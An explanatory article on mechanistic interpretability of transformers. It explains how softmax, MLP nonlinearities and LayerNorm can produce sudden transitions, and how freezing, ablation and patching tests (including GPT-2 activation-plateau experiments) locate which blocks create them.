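# Which parts of a transformer cause sudden transitions, and how freezing and ablation tests find them

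## What is a sudden transition in a transformer, and which parts could produce one?

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A small change to one of the model's internal values usually changes the output a little, and one more step of training usually lowers the loss, the measure of prediction error, slightly. But sudden transitions can also occur. The output can flip midway through a smooth change, an internal quantity can jump between one layer and the next, or the loss can stay level for a long stretch of training and then fall within a short one.

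A sudden transition is a change that is abrupt compared with the change in whatever the researcher varies. To find which component causes one, researchers either hold a component's output or weights fixed (freezing) or remove the information it carries (ablation), then check whether the transition still occurs. Both tests depend on how the transformer's components are connected.

### The parts of a transformer

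The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every later part of the model adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries information between the other parts of the model. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

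Two kinds of block take turns adding to the stream. An attention block moves information between token positions. An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. One of each makes a layer; papers often call that pair a block, but the freezing tests treat the two separately, so the word here means one or the other. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that many of these experiments use, each block first passes its input through LayerNorm, an operation that rescales the vector to a standard size. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sets out this convention, under which layer $\ell$ updates the stream $h$ in two steps:

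$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(h'_\ell)).$$

After the last layer, a final linear map turns the stream into one score, or logit, for every possible next token.

Both steps are additions, so the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this central to taking models apart. A researcher can hold one term of the sum fixed and let the others vary. But the terms are not independent, because each block computes its output from what earlier blocks have added.

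An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. From the vector $x_i$ at each position, a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the product of query and key, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of those vectors. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

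$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}.$$

These weights are the attention pattern. The head then adds $W_O \sum_j p_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at position $i$. In GPT-style language models, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

The MLP block computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector $x$ to a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, and $W_2$ brings the result back to the size of the stream.

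### What the researcher varies

The cleanest experiments vary an activation, a vector the model computes as it runs. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) use pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They record the residual stream at the last position after the first layer for each prompt, which gives two vectors $a$ and $b$. Then they insert the mixture $a + \alpha(b - a)$ into a run of the model, which is called patching, and record the output as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. A range of $\alpha$ over which the output hardly changes is an activation plateau, and the narrow range over which it changes fast is a boundary. The weights stay fixed, so the aim is to find a block that responds steeply to a smooth change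 in its input.

Layer number, unlike $\alpha$, is discrete. To study changes across layers, a researcher gives the model one input and tracks some quantity from layer to layer in a single run. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) does this for Llama 3.1 70B and finds that the size of each layer's contribution, relative to the residual stream, drops sharply near the middle of the network. A researcher can always vary $\alpha$ in finer steps and see a boundary widen into a slope, but there is nothing to measure between layer 10 and layer 11. A change across layers can therefore be called abrupt only if it is large compared with the changes on either side, and the block to look for is one whose output differs markedly from its neighbours'.

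When the training step varies, the weights change. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) train a two-layer transformer with no MLP blocks to label an image after seeing two labelled examples. For a while the model picks between the two labels at random and is right half the time. The loss plateaus, then falls to nearly zero. The cause of such a drop lies in how the model learned, and may not be visible in the finished weights.

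### How to measure abruptness

Every operation in a transformer is continuous, so an interpolation never produces a true jump. It produces steeper or shallower slopes, and comparing them takes a number. Let $A$ and $B$ be the outputs at the two ends of the interpolation and $x$ the output somewhere between. The relative distance is

$$d = \frac{\lVert x - A\rVert}{\lVert x - A\rVert + \lVert x - B\rVert}.$$

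$d$ is 0 at the first end, 1 at the second, and one half wherever the output is equally far from both. Sharpness is the steepest slope of $d$ plotted against $\alpha$. Both $d$ and $\alpha$ go from 0 to 1, so the average slope is 1 and sharpness cannot be lower. An output that moves in a straight line at constant speed has a sharpness of 1. A sharpness of 10 means that $d$ rises ten times as fast at the boundary as it does on average. With the 50 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ that Janiak and colleagues use, the measured slope cannot exceed 49.

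The measure $d$ can show a plateau while the output is moving, because the output can move far sideways without changing the ratio of its distances to $A$ and $B$. Janiak and colleagues instead divide the output's distance from $A$ by the distance between $A$ and $B$. Their measure agrees with $d$ when the output moves along the straight line from $A$ to $B$ but can differ otherwise, so slopes from the two measures are not interchangeable. The choice of score matters even more for training curves, because an all-or-nothing score such as exact-match accuracy can make gradual improvement look like a jump.

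### Operations that can bend a straight line

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is linear, and linear arithmetic cannot make a plateau. A linear map sends any mixture of two vectors, such as their midpoint, to the same mixture of their images, so $d$ stays equal to $\alpha$. This rules out all the weight matrices, the additions to the stream and the final map to logits, which leaves four operations as candidates.

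The softmax is the most obviously step-like of them. With only two tokens to read from, the weight on the first is

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}},$$

which is the logistic function of the score difference: an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends. A difference of −4 gives the first token under 2% of the weight, and a difference of +4 gives it over 98%. Suppose an interpolation moves the difference steadily from −20 to +20. Nearly the whole switch then happens within a fifth of the path, and the head's output, if the two values stay fixed, has a sharpness of 10. If the difference runs only from −2 to +2, the same formula gives about 1.3, hardly a bend at all. So whether a softmax makes a step depends on how far apart the trained weights push the scores. More tokens do not alter the shape, because each weight is still a logistic function of that token's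 score minus a combined score for the rest.

The product of queries and keys curves more gently. When only the last token's vector moves, the keys of earlier tokens stay fixed, so each score against them is linear in $\alpha$ as long as the query is. The last token's score with itself is quadratic in $\alpha$ because its query and key both move (the same happens when the pattern multiplies that token's own value). A quadratic has no flat ends, so it cannot form a plateau alone. But it can shift the point at which a head switches when it passes through a softmax, or make the head switch on and then off again.

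In the MLP block the bend comes from the activation function. The simplest is ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which is zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. GPT-2 uses GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution; it is roughly a ReLU with a rounded corner. One such neuron gives a single corner, flat on one side and rising on the other. Two neurons with opposite output weights give a full step:

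$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z + \delta) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - \delta)}{2\delta}$$

is 0 below $-\delta$, 1 above $\delta$, and a ramp of slope $1/(2\delta)$ in between. The weights set $\delta$, so an MLP block can make the ramp as steep as training requires. Newer models complicate the picture a little. Llama 3, for instance, has a gated MLP, which multiplies two projections of the input together and so adds a product to the bend.

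Last comes LayerNorm. Apart from a learned scale and offset, it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's entries and $s$ their standard deviation, which is proportional to the vector's length once the mean is gone. Dividing by length leaves only direction, and direction does not change evenly along a straight line. It turns fastest where the line passes closest to the origin. For two vectors of equal length at an angle $\theta$, the direction at the midpoint turns $2\tan(\theta/2)/\theta$ times as fast as on average. At a right angle that comes to 1.27, and at 170 degrees to 7.7, so LayerNorm bends sharply only when the endpoints point in nearly opposite directions. Spherical interpolation, which turns the direction at a constant rate, avoids the effect at the point where the researcher inserts the vector.

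The last candidate, LayerNorm, could bend the curve because its scaling factor depends on the input, which changes during an interpolation. LayerNorm is easy to overlook because Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations, reasoning that it merges into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling, and Barez and colleagues do the same "for a fixed input".

The formulas alone therefore do not show which part causes a sudden transition. The MLP has corners, and the softmax in attention has flat ends and a steep middle, so either could produce one. Finding out which operation a trained model relies on requires an experiment, which is why researchers interpolating in GPT-2 froze the attention blocks and the MLP blocks separately.

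### How mild bends add up to a step

Several layers can produce a sudden transition together even if none of them is steep. Suppose, for simplicity, that a number $u$ between 0 and 1 describes how far the stream has moved from the first endpoint towards the second, and that every layer replaces $u$ with $3u^2 - 2u^3$. This leaves 0, one half and 1 unchanged and moves every other value slightly towards the nearer end. The curve is a gentle S with a maximum slope of 1.5, at the midpoint. By the chain rule the slopes multiply, so five such layers have a slope of about 7.6 at the midpoint, and ten have about 58. A point that starts 40% of the way along is less than 3% of the way along after five layers.

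Real layers compound less readily than those in the example. Each one adds its output to a residual stream that carries the old vector forward, which dilutes the bend. The slopes also compound only if the layers bend in the same place. If one layer is steep where the next is flat, the product may be small. But the example still shows that the output can have a sharp boundary that no single layer produces. A researcher who freezes one layer at a time might then see the curve soften slightly each time and never find a single source.

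### Why a drop in training loss needs no sharp operation

Error can drop suddenly during training even in a network that has none of the four nonlinear operations. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) analysed deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of weight matrices. A single matrix could compute the same function. Yet during training the network's error can stay on a long plateau and then fall rapidly, because the output depends on a product of weights, and each weight learns slowly while the others are still near zero.

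Transformers contain many such products, because queries multiply keys and later layers operate on the output of earlier ones. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) shows for a simplified attention model that when all weights start out small, the query and key weights stay small through the whole first stage of training. Abrupt learning does not depend on the softmax either, since *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) studies it in one- and two-layer transformers with linear attention.

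The best-known sudden transition in language models is the formation of the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the circuit predicts "B". It uses two attention heads. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, and an induction head in a later layer uses that information to find the token that followed "A" last time. Singh and colleagues note that neither head is presumably useful without the other. Both can therefore develop smoothly while the loss stays flat. The loss drops when the last missing part works well enough for the whole circuit to function.

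Searching the finished model for its steepest operation would miss a cause of this kind. The mathematics is exact for the linear case, but extending it to transformers requires strong assumptions. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* points out that earlier proofs need a restricted form of attention and starting weights close to zero. Barez and colleagues judge that the link between these dynamics and how attention heads specialise is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

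## How does holding one block's output fixed separate its effect from the others'?

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can overwrite one block's output and let the model recompute everything that comes after it. To find out which blocks cause a sharp boundary, the researcher first runs the interpolation normally and records, at every value of $\alpha$, the model's output and what each attention and MLP block adds to the stream. A second run replaces each attention block's output with a fixed vector, such as that block's average output in the first run, while the MLP blocks still respond to their inputs. A third run freezes the MLP blocks and lets the attention blocks respond.

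The researcher then compares the sharpness of the three resulting curves. If the boundary is just as steep with the attention outputs frozen, it did not depend on those outputs changing with $\alpha$, but if the curve becomes a straight line, the boundary did depend on that change.

### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream is a single number and the model has one attention block and one MLP block. The stream starts at $\alpha$, and attention adds $0.5\alpha$. The MLP therefore reads $u = 1.5\alpha$, and it adds $3\sigma(20(u - 0.75))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the S-shaped curve from the softmax with two tokens. The output is

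$$y = 1.5\alpha + 3\sigma(30(\alpha - 0.5)).$$

Between $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.6$ it rises by about 3.02, two thirds of its rise over the whole path.

Attention adds 0.25 on average over the path, and freezing its output at that value gives $y = \alpha + 0.25 + 3\sigma(20(\alpha - 0.5))$. The MLP adds 1.5 on average, and freezing its output at that value gives $y = 1.5\alpha + 1.5$, a straight line.

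| | Rise from α = 0.4 to 0.6 | Rise over the whole path | Steepest slope | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 3.02 | 4.5 | 24 | 5.3 |
| Attention frozen at 0.25 | 2.48 | 4.0 | 16 | 4.0 |
| MLP frozen at 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The MLP produces the step. Attention is exactly linear here, but freezing it still lowers the sharpness from 5.3 to 4.0 because attention amplifies the MLP's input. With attention active, $u$ increases 1.5 times as fast, so the MLP passes through the steep part of its curve over a shorter range of $\alpha$. A drop in sharpness after freezing a block is therefore not evidence that the block is nonlinear.

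Freezing also moves the endpoints. With the MLP frozen, the output runs from 1.5 to 3 instead of 0 to 4.5. The table's values are relative to each curve's own endpoints. Measured against the original endpoints, the same straight line would go from $d = 1/3$ to $d = 2/3$ and have a slope of one third, which is below the minimum possible sharpness. That slope would combine a change in the curve's shape with a shift in its endpoints, so a researcher should recompute the endpoints for each run and report the shift separately.

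### Why the blocks' shares do not add up

Subtracting the output's rise with one block frozen from its full rise gives that block's effect, including any part that also depends on the other block. The output rises by 3.02 with nothing frozen and by 2.48 with attention frozen, a difference of 0.53 for attention (from the unrounded values). The same subtraction gives 2.72 for the MLP. With both blocks frozen, the stream alone contributes 0.20. These three add up to 3.45, which is 0.43 more than the full rise, because the subtraction counts part of the MLP's step for both blocks. That part exists only because attention speeds up the MLP's input.

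Statisticians who study causes know this problem well. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the controlled direct effect of a change from $x^*$ to $x$ as

$$\mathrm{CDE}_z = Y_{xz} - Y_{x^*z},$$

where $Y$ is the outcome and $z$ is the value at which the experimenter holds the intermediate variables. Freezing attention measures exactly this: $x$ is the position on the interpolation, $z$ is the fixed attention output, and the 2.48 is the effect of moving $\alpha$ by every route except through attention. Subtracting it from the total does not in general give the effect that goes through attention. *Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning* (2020) notes that it does so only if the treatment and the intermediate variable do not interact, and here they do, inside the MLP.

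Pearl's remedy is to leave the treatment off and set the intermediate variable to the value it would have had under treatment. This is rarely possible with patients, because it requires observing the same person both treated and untreated, but anyone with a transformer's weights can run it twice on the same input. In the example, the researcher keeps the stream at $\alpha = 0.4$ and patches in the attention output from $\alpha = 0.6$. The output rises by 0.76, compared with the 0.53 from subtraction. Both figures are correct, but they measure slightly different effects. Neither is attention's share of the step, because no such share exists when blocks interact. The freezing test is therefore safer for checking whether a transition survives than for assigning each block a percentage of it.

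### Necessary and sufficient

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two directions of patching in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Inserting an activation from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt tests whether the original activation is necessary for the behaviour. Inserting an activation from the original prompt into a run on the altered prompt tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. They stress that neither result implies the other.

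Freezing one block removes information from a model that otherwise works normally, so it tests necessity. Variation in that block's output was necessary if the transition vanishes, and unnecessary if it survives. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how little either result implies about the other blocks. If a behaviour needs both component A *and* component B, disrupting either one breaks it, so each looks like the cause even though neither could produce the behaviour alone. If A *or* B is enough, disrupting just one changes nothing because the other is still intact. A researcher who froze them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, which is why some studies also disable components in pairs.

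To show that a block is sufficient, a researcher has to freeze everything else. With only two kinds of block, freezing all the attention blocks leaves only the MLP blocks free to vary, so one run tests both whether attention is necessary and whether the MLPs are sufficient. In the worked example, variation in the MLP is sufficient for a sharpness of 4.0 but not for the full 5.3. Unlike the example, GPT-2 also has LayerNorm operations, which belong to neither kind of block output and remain active when the attention outputs are frozen. If a boundary remains in that run, the MLPs and LayerNorm are sufficient together.

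Testing whether a single layer's MLP is sufficient requires freezing all the attention blocks and every other MLP. Single-layer tests can miss an effect that many layers produce together. In the earlier example of ten mildly bent layers, straightening one lowers the combined slope only from about 58 to 38, so no single layer is necessary for a steep boundary. One layer alone gives a slope of 1.5, so none is sufficient either. Freezing all blocks of one kind at once avoids this problem but doesn't show which layers matter.

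### Choosing the fixed value

A transformer has no setting that switches a block off. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a component's output has no null value, so a researcher who wants to remove it must write something in its place. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, express this with the notation $f(x \mid do(f^c(x) = \tilde h))$: the output of the model $f$ on input $x$ when the researcher sets component $c$ to the value $\tilde h$. The usual choices for $\tilde h$ are these:

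- *Zero*, so that the component adds nothing to the stream.
- *The mean* of the component's output over some set of inputs.
- *A resampled value*, which is the component's output on a different input.
- *The optimal constant*, which does the least damage to the model's predictions.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral replacement for a component's output. The later blocks learned to work with whatever the component usually adds. If that is a large vector in roughly the same direction each time, zero is an unusual value.

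When a block's output is fixed at a mean or resampled value, the result depends on which inputs the researcher draws from. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both methods delete the information that varies across those inputs and preserve what is constant. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language, while activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" change the language but may leave factual recall intact. Averaging over the steps of an interpolation uses a very narrow set of inputs, so it removes information about the position along the path and keeps everything the two prompts share. An average over ordinary text would also remove information about the sentence itself, which the interpolation does not vary.

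When a freezing test replaces a block's output with a resampled value, the researcher has to draw that value once and keep it for the whole interpolation. Drawing a new value at each step would make the block's output change randomly between steps, which could create boundaries that don't come from the model.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the optimal constant. Let $M(X)$ be the full model's output on an input $X$, and $M_A(X, a)$ its output when component $A$ has the value $a$. The optimal constant is

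$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the two outputs differ. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Their proof that no other replacement does less damage, as long as it carries no information about the input, is short. A random replacement causes the average of the damage done by the values it can take, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. In an interpolation, $X$ would range over the steps of the path. By symmetry, the optimal constants in the worked example are the means, 0.25 and 1.5. A real model offers no such guarantee.

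The choice of frozen value matters even in the worked example. If attention is frozen at zero, the MLP reads $u = \alpha$ and its step moves from $\alpha = 0.5$ to $\alpha = 0.75$. The output then rises by only 0.34 between 0.4 and 0.6, so a researcher who looked only at that window would think the step had disappeared, although the sharpness over the whole path is still 4.0. The differences can be large in real models. When *Through the Looking Glass* kept only one circuit, it preserved 33% of predictions with everything else set to zero and 3% with everything else set to resampled values.

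### Freezing patterns and freezing weights

Researchers can also hold something other than a block's output fixed, and the conclusion changes accordingly.

| Intervention | What can still change | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing an output while the input or an earlier activation varies | The other blocks' outputs | Whether the transition needs this block's output to vary |
| Ablating an output | The other blocks' outputs | Whether a behaviour needs the information this block carries |
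| Freezing an attention pattern | The values that the head reads | Whether the transition needs the head to change where it reads |
| Freezing weights during training | The component's output, because its input changes | Whether the drop in loss needs this component to learn |

Freezing and ablation can insert the same vector at the same place in the model, but they make different comparisons. In a freezing test, the researcher holds a block's output constant while varying something else, and measures how steeply the result changes. In an ablation, the researcher compares the model with and without the component's information on the same input. Researchers use ablation to study jumps from one layer to the next, because freezing requires something to vary and nothing is varied in a single run.

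Freezing only the attention pattern is a narrower intervention. The head still copies information between positions, but the weight it gives each position is fixed, so its output is linear in the vectors it reads. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use this linearity in *Circuit Tracing*. They hold the attention patterns and LayerNorm's scaling factors at their values on the prompt under study, and they replace the MLP neurons with more interpretable features. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features.

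Holding attention patterns fixed hides any influence that acts by changing them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of an 18-layer model that completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in their attribution graph. They suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns, which their method holds fixed. Freezing only these patterns can also help locate the source of a sudden transition. If the boundary disappears, it depended on the heads changing where they read. If it remains, it came from elsewhere, such as the MLP blocks or the content that the heads copied.

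Freezing a component's weights, unlike fixing its output, still lets the output change during training. Suppose a researcher leaves the query and key weights at their random starting values and trains the rest of the model. The attention patterns can still change, because training the token vectors and earlier blocks changes the vectors that those weights multiply. If the loss drops anyway, the query and key weights didn't need to learn. The component may still be essential, because the rest of the model may have learned to use it with its random weights.

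### Creating a bend and passing one on

A block can be necessary for a transition without creating it. Suppose the MLP in layer 1 makes a sharp step, but writes it in a direction of the residual stream that the final map to logits doesn't use. An attention head in layer 2 then copies the step into a direction that the map does use. Freezing the attention block in layer 2 removes the step from the output, just as it would if the head's own softmax had made the step.

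Path patching can partly distinguish these cases. It changes a component's output only for one particular later component. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for finding out whether a component acts on the output directly or through another component. In the worked example, the researcher would give the MLP the frozen attention output but let the real attention output go straight to the model's output. This reduces the rise between 0.4 and 0.6 by 0.43, while freezing only the direct route reduces it by 0.10. Most of attention's effect therefore passes through the MLP, but we can't tell from these numbers which of the two blocks bends the curve.

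To test whether a boundary depends on a block's nonlinearity or the block only passes it on, the researcher can replace the block with its best linear approximation, which still passes variation on but adds no nonlinearity. The researcher would collect many of the block's inputs $x$ and outputs, fit a matrix $W$ and vector $b$ so that $Wx + b$ is as close as possible to the outputs, and run the interpolation with that map in the block's place. If a boundary disappears under freezing but survives this replacement, the block was passing it on. If it disappears under both, the boundary needed the block's nonlinearity. The map has to act on the input that the block actually receives during the run. Making the block's output move in a straight line as $\alpha$ increases would also remove any bend that came from earlier layers.

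In the worked example, replacing attention with its best linear fit over the path changes nothing, because attention is already linear, and the sharpness stays at 5.3. Replacing the MLP in the same way gives a map with a slope of about 3 in $u$. The output then rises by 1.19 between 0.4 and 0.6, much more than the 0.30 with the MLP frozen, but in a straight line, with a sharpness of 1. Together, these results show that the MLP produces the step and attention acts as an amplifier.

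No published interpolation experiment appears to have run this control, so its use here rests on an argument about what it would show. The replacement is feasible. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) fitted such maps to single MLPs in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research models, using 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLP in layer 8 raised perplexity by only 1.6%, while replacing the one in the last layer raised it by 12.3%. In GPT-2 Large, no single replacement raised it by more than 3.7%. Pythia was more sensitive, and replacing the first layer's MLP in its 2.8-billion-parameter model raised perplexity by 513%.

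The small losses in GPT-2 do not show that its MLPs are too nearly linear to create sharp boundaries. Balogh finds that most MLP computations are close to linear but a small, context-dependent minority are not. A boundary takes up only a narrow stretch of an interpolation and could fall in that minority. Ordinary text also doesn't produce the activation at the midpoint of an interpolation, so a map fitted to ordinary text might fit poorly there. Balogh's figures are for single layers, so they cannot rule out mild bends that add up across layers. A proper control would replace all the MLPs together, but then the linear maps' errors would also add up. Because Balogh fitted his maps to the MLP's input after LayerNorm, any bend from LayerNorm would remain.

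There is less evidence for attention. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) fitted separate linear maps to the attention, LayerNorm and MLP parts of GPT-2 and found that replacing attention did less harm than replacing LayerNorm or the MLP. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) trained a linear attention layer to reproduce the outputs of a softmax layer and then compared the test loss. This isolates the softmax well, but linear attention still multiplies queries, keys and values together, so a token's attention to itself would remain nonlinear. Neither experiment involved a transition.

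### What the test assumes

To attribute a freezing result to one part of a transformer, a researcher must be able to change that part without changing the others. This is easier than in medicine, because software can overwrite a vector exactly. Li and Janson require every ablation to change only the chosen component's value. Later blocks keep their weights but still respond to the altered residual stream.

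The fixed value must also remove information without adding any. Li and Janson call this "deletion" and distinguish it from "spoofing", in which the replacement inserts false information. Spoofing may make the model treat the input as a different one, or the replacement may contradict the rest of the stream in a way that never happened in training. Even a mean over the interpolation risks spoofing, because at $\alpha = 0$ the stream contains the first prompt's last word, while the frozen attention output is partly suited to the second prompt's last word.

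The result of a freezing test can depend on the fixed value. In Pearl's example, a drug works only in the presence of aspirin, so an experimenter who holds aspirin at zero finds that the drug has no effect. Similarly, if a researcher in the worked example freezes attention at −1, a value from some other prompt, the MLP's input runs from −1 to 0 and never gets near 0.75, where its step lies. The step vanishes, and the researcher would conclude that variation in attention was necessary, although the step survives when attention is frozen at 0 or 0.25. Repeating the test with several fixed values would expose the mistake.

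Finally, the rest of the model must keep working as it did before. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are normally inactive on a task but take over part of it when a researcher disables the heads that usually perform it. If something similar happens during a freezing test, the transition can still occur even though the frozen block normally produces it.

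## Which blocks create the sharp boundaries between activation plateaus?

Researchers came across activation plateaus while testing a theory about noise. Neural networks seem to represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, which works only if the features' directions overlap. This arrangement, called superposition, creates noise because each active feature also produces a little activity along the directions of others. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, reasoned that a network that computes this way must suppress small disturbances, so slightly changing a real activation should leave the output almost unchanged.

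To test this, they ran ten-token passages of web text through GPT-2 small. At the last token, between the first and second layers, they rotated the residual stream vector in a random direction without changing its length. They then compared the model's predictions with the original ones using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For real activations, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. For artificial vectors drawn at random from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, it rose immediately.

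Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, warned that the explanation might be trivial, since GPT-2 may behave oddly away from its usual activations. A commenter added that a model that behaves correctly and represents features as directions would have plateaus even without superposition. Heimersheim accepted that superposition might not be the reason but thought that explaining the results still required some kind of error correction. In the same report, pushes towards another real activation left the plateau sooner than random pushes. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of comparison direction, and Heimersheim now thinks this may explain most of the difference.

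Janiak and colleagues tested larger models and many more prompts, interpolating between 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median steepest slope rose with model size in both families. It also rose during training, and levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion-parameter one. In randomly initialised models, the curves were close to straight lines. Those models have the same softmaxes, activation functions and normalisations as the trained ones, so training must set the weights in a way that makes these operations bend the curve.

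A median over many pairs could rise because more pairs cross a boundary or because each boundary gets steeper. To look at the second possibility, Janiak and colleagues took a flat slice of activation space through three real activations in OLMo-7B and coloured each point by how closely its output matched the outputs of those three activations. Early in training the colours blended smoothly. Later they formed solid patches with increasingly sharp edges, so the boundaries had sharpened, at least in that slice. Some pairs of prompts don't cross a boundary. In the smallest Qwen2 model, for example, "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight curve.

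### Every layer sharpens the boundary a little

Neither of these experiments separated attention from the MLPs. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, did so in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. Their prompts differ only in the last token, for example "The house was big" and "The house was in". They recorded the two residual stream vectors $a$ and $b$ at that token early in the model and interpolated between them along an arc:

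$$x(\alpha) = \big[(1-\alpha)\lVert a\rVert + \alpha\lVert b\rVert\big]\,\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)\,\hat a + \sin(\alpha\theta)\,\hat b}{\sin\theta},$$

where $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are the directions of the two vectors and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The fraction turns the direction at a constant rate, and the bracket changes the length evenly from one endpoint to the other. A straight path would cut the corner. For two vectors of equal length at a right angle, its midpoint is 29% shorter than either end, and a change in the output there might come from the unusual length.

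The relative distance $d$ showed flat stretches with a sharp boundary for some pairs and an almost straight line for others. To find where the boundary arises, Shinkle and Heimersheim first kept the interpolation at an early layer and measured $d$ after each later layer. Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary steeper. They then measured $d$ only at the last layer and moved the interpolation to later layers, which made the boundary softer.

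In both runs, moving one endpoint changed both the number of layers in between and which layers they were. A third run therefore moved a window with a fixed number of layers through the model. At every position, a wider window gave a sharper boundary, and a window of the same width sharpened the boundary more near the start of the model than near the end.

Many layers must contribute to the sharp boundaries, as in the earlier example of mild bends that multiply. If a single layer were responsible, any interpolation that began after it would give a straight line, yet plateaus appeared even when the interpolation began late. A freezing test should therefore compare all the attention blocks with all the MLP blocks.

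### Freezing attention, then freezing the MLPs

Shinkle and Heimersheim froze either the attention blocks or the MLP blocks by replacing each block's output with its average over all the interpolation steps. Freezing the attention outputs changed the curves relatively little and left the plateaus in place, while freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely. They concluded that variation in the MLP outputs is necessary and largely sufficient for plateaus, and that variation in the attention outputs is unnecessary.

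The boundary did not survive freezing the MLPs in the second run, which also rules out the possibility that either attention or the MLPs could create it without the other. So in GPT-2 Large, the MLPs and LayerNorm can create a boundary while attention outputs stay constant, but attention and LayerNorm cannot create one while MLP outputs stay constant.

The strength of this evidence depends partly on whether the test froze all layers at once. Shinkle and Heimersheim write that they set the outputs "at each layer", and they infer that any remaining variation must come from the other kind of block. That inference holds only if all 36 blocks of a kind were constant in the same run, so they almost certainly froze them all together.

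The small number of prompts is a bigger weakness. The published curves show one pair with plateaus and one without, and Shinkle and Heimersheim don't report how many pairs they tried or an average over them. The result may well be typical, but two pairs are too few to show how often attention matters more than it does here. Measuring sharpness before and after freezing for each of the 1,000 pairs that Janiak and colleagues used would show how often that happens.

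They also do not state whether they recomputed the endpoints $A$ and $B$ after freezing. Their basic procedure measures distance to the model's original outputs for the two prompts, and they plot the frozen runs "as above", which suggests they kept the original endpoints. This matters for the MLP run because the original endpoints can make a frozen curve look flatter than it is, as in the worked example. If the frozen model's outputs spanned only a fifth of the line from $A$ to $B$, a boundary with a sharpness of 5 relative to the frozen model's own endpoints would look like a ripple on the plot.

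This problem does not affect the attention run. If the endpoints were the original ones, the frozen curve stayed close to the original even in absolute terms, and if they were new, it still kept its shape. The evidence that boundaries do not need attention to vary is therefore stronger than the evidence that they disappear entirely without the MLPs.

### Does LayerNorm contribute?

Neither run freezes LayerNorm. To test whether plateaus depend on it, Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the basic interpolation in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm. Other researchers had made this version by replacing each LayerNorm with a linear operation and then training the model further to restore its performance. Its curves were almost identical to those of the ordinary model, only slightly less sharp.

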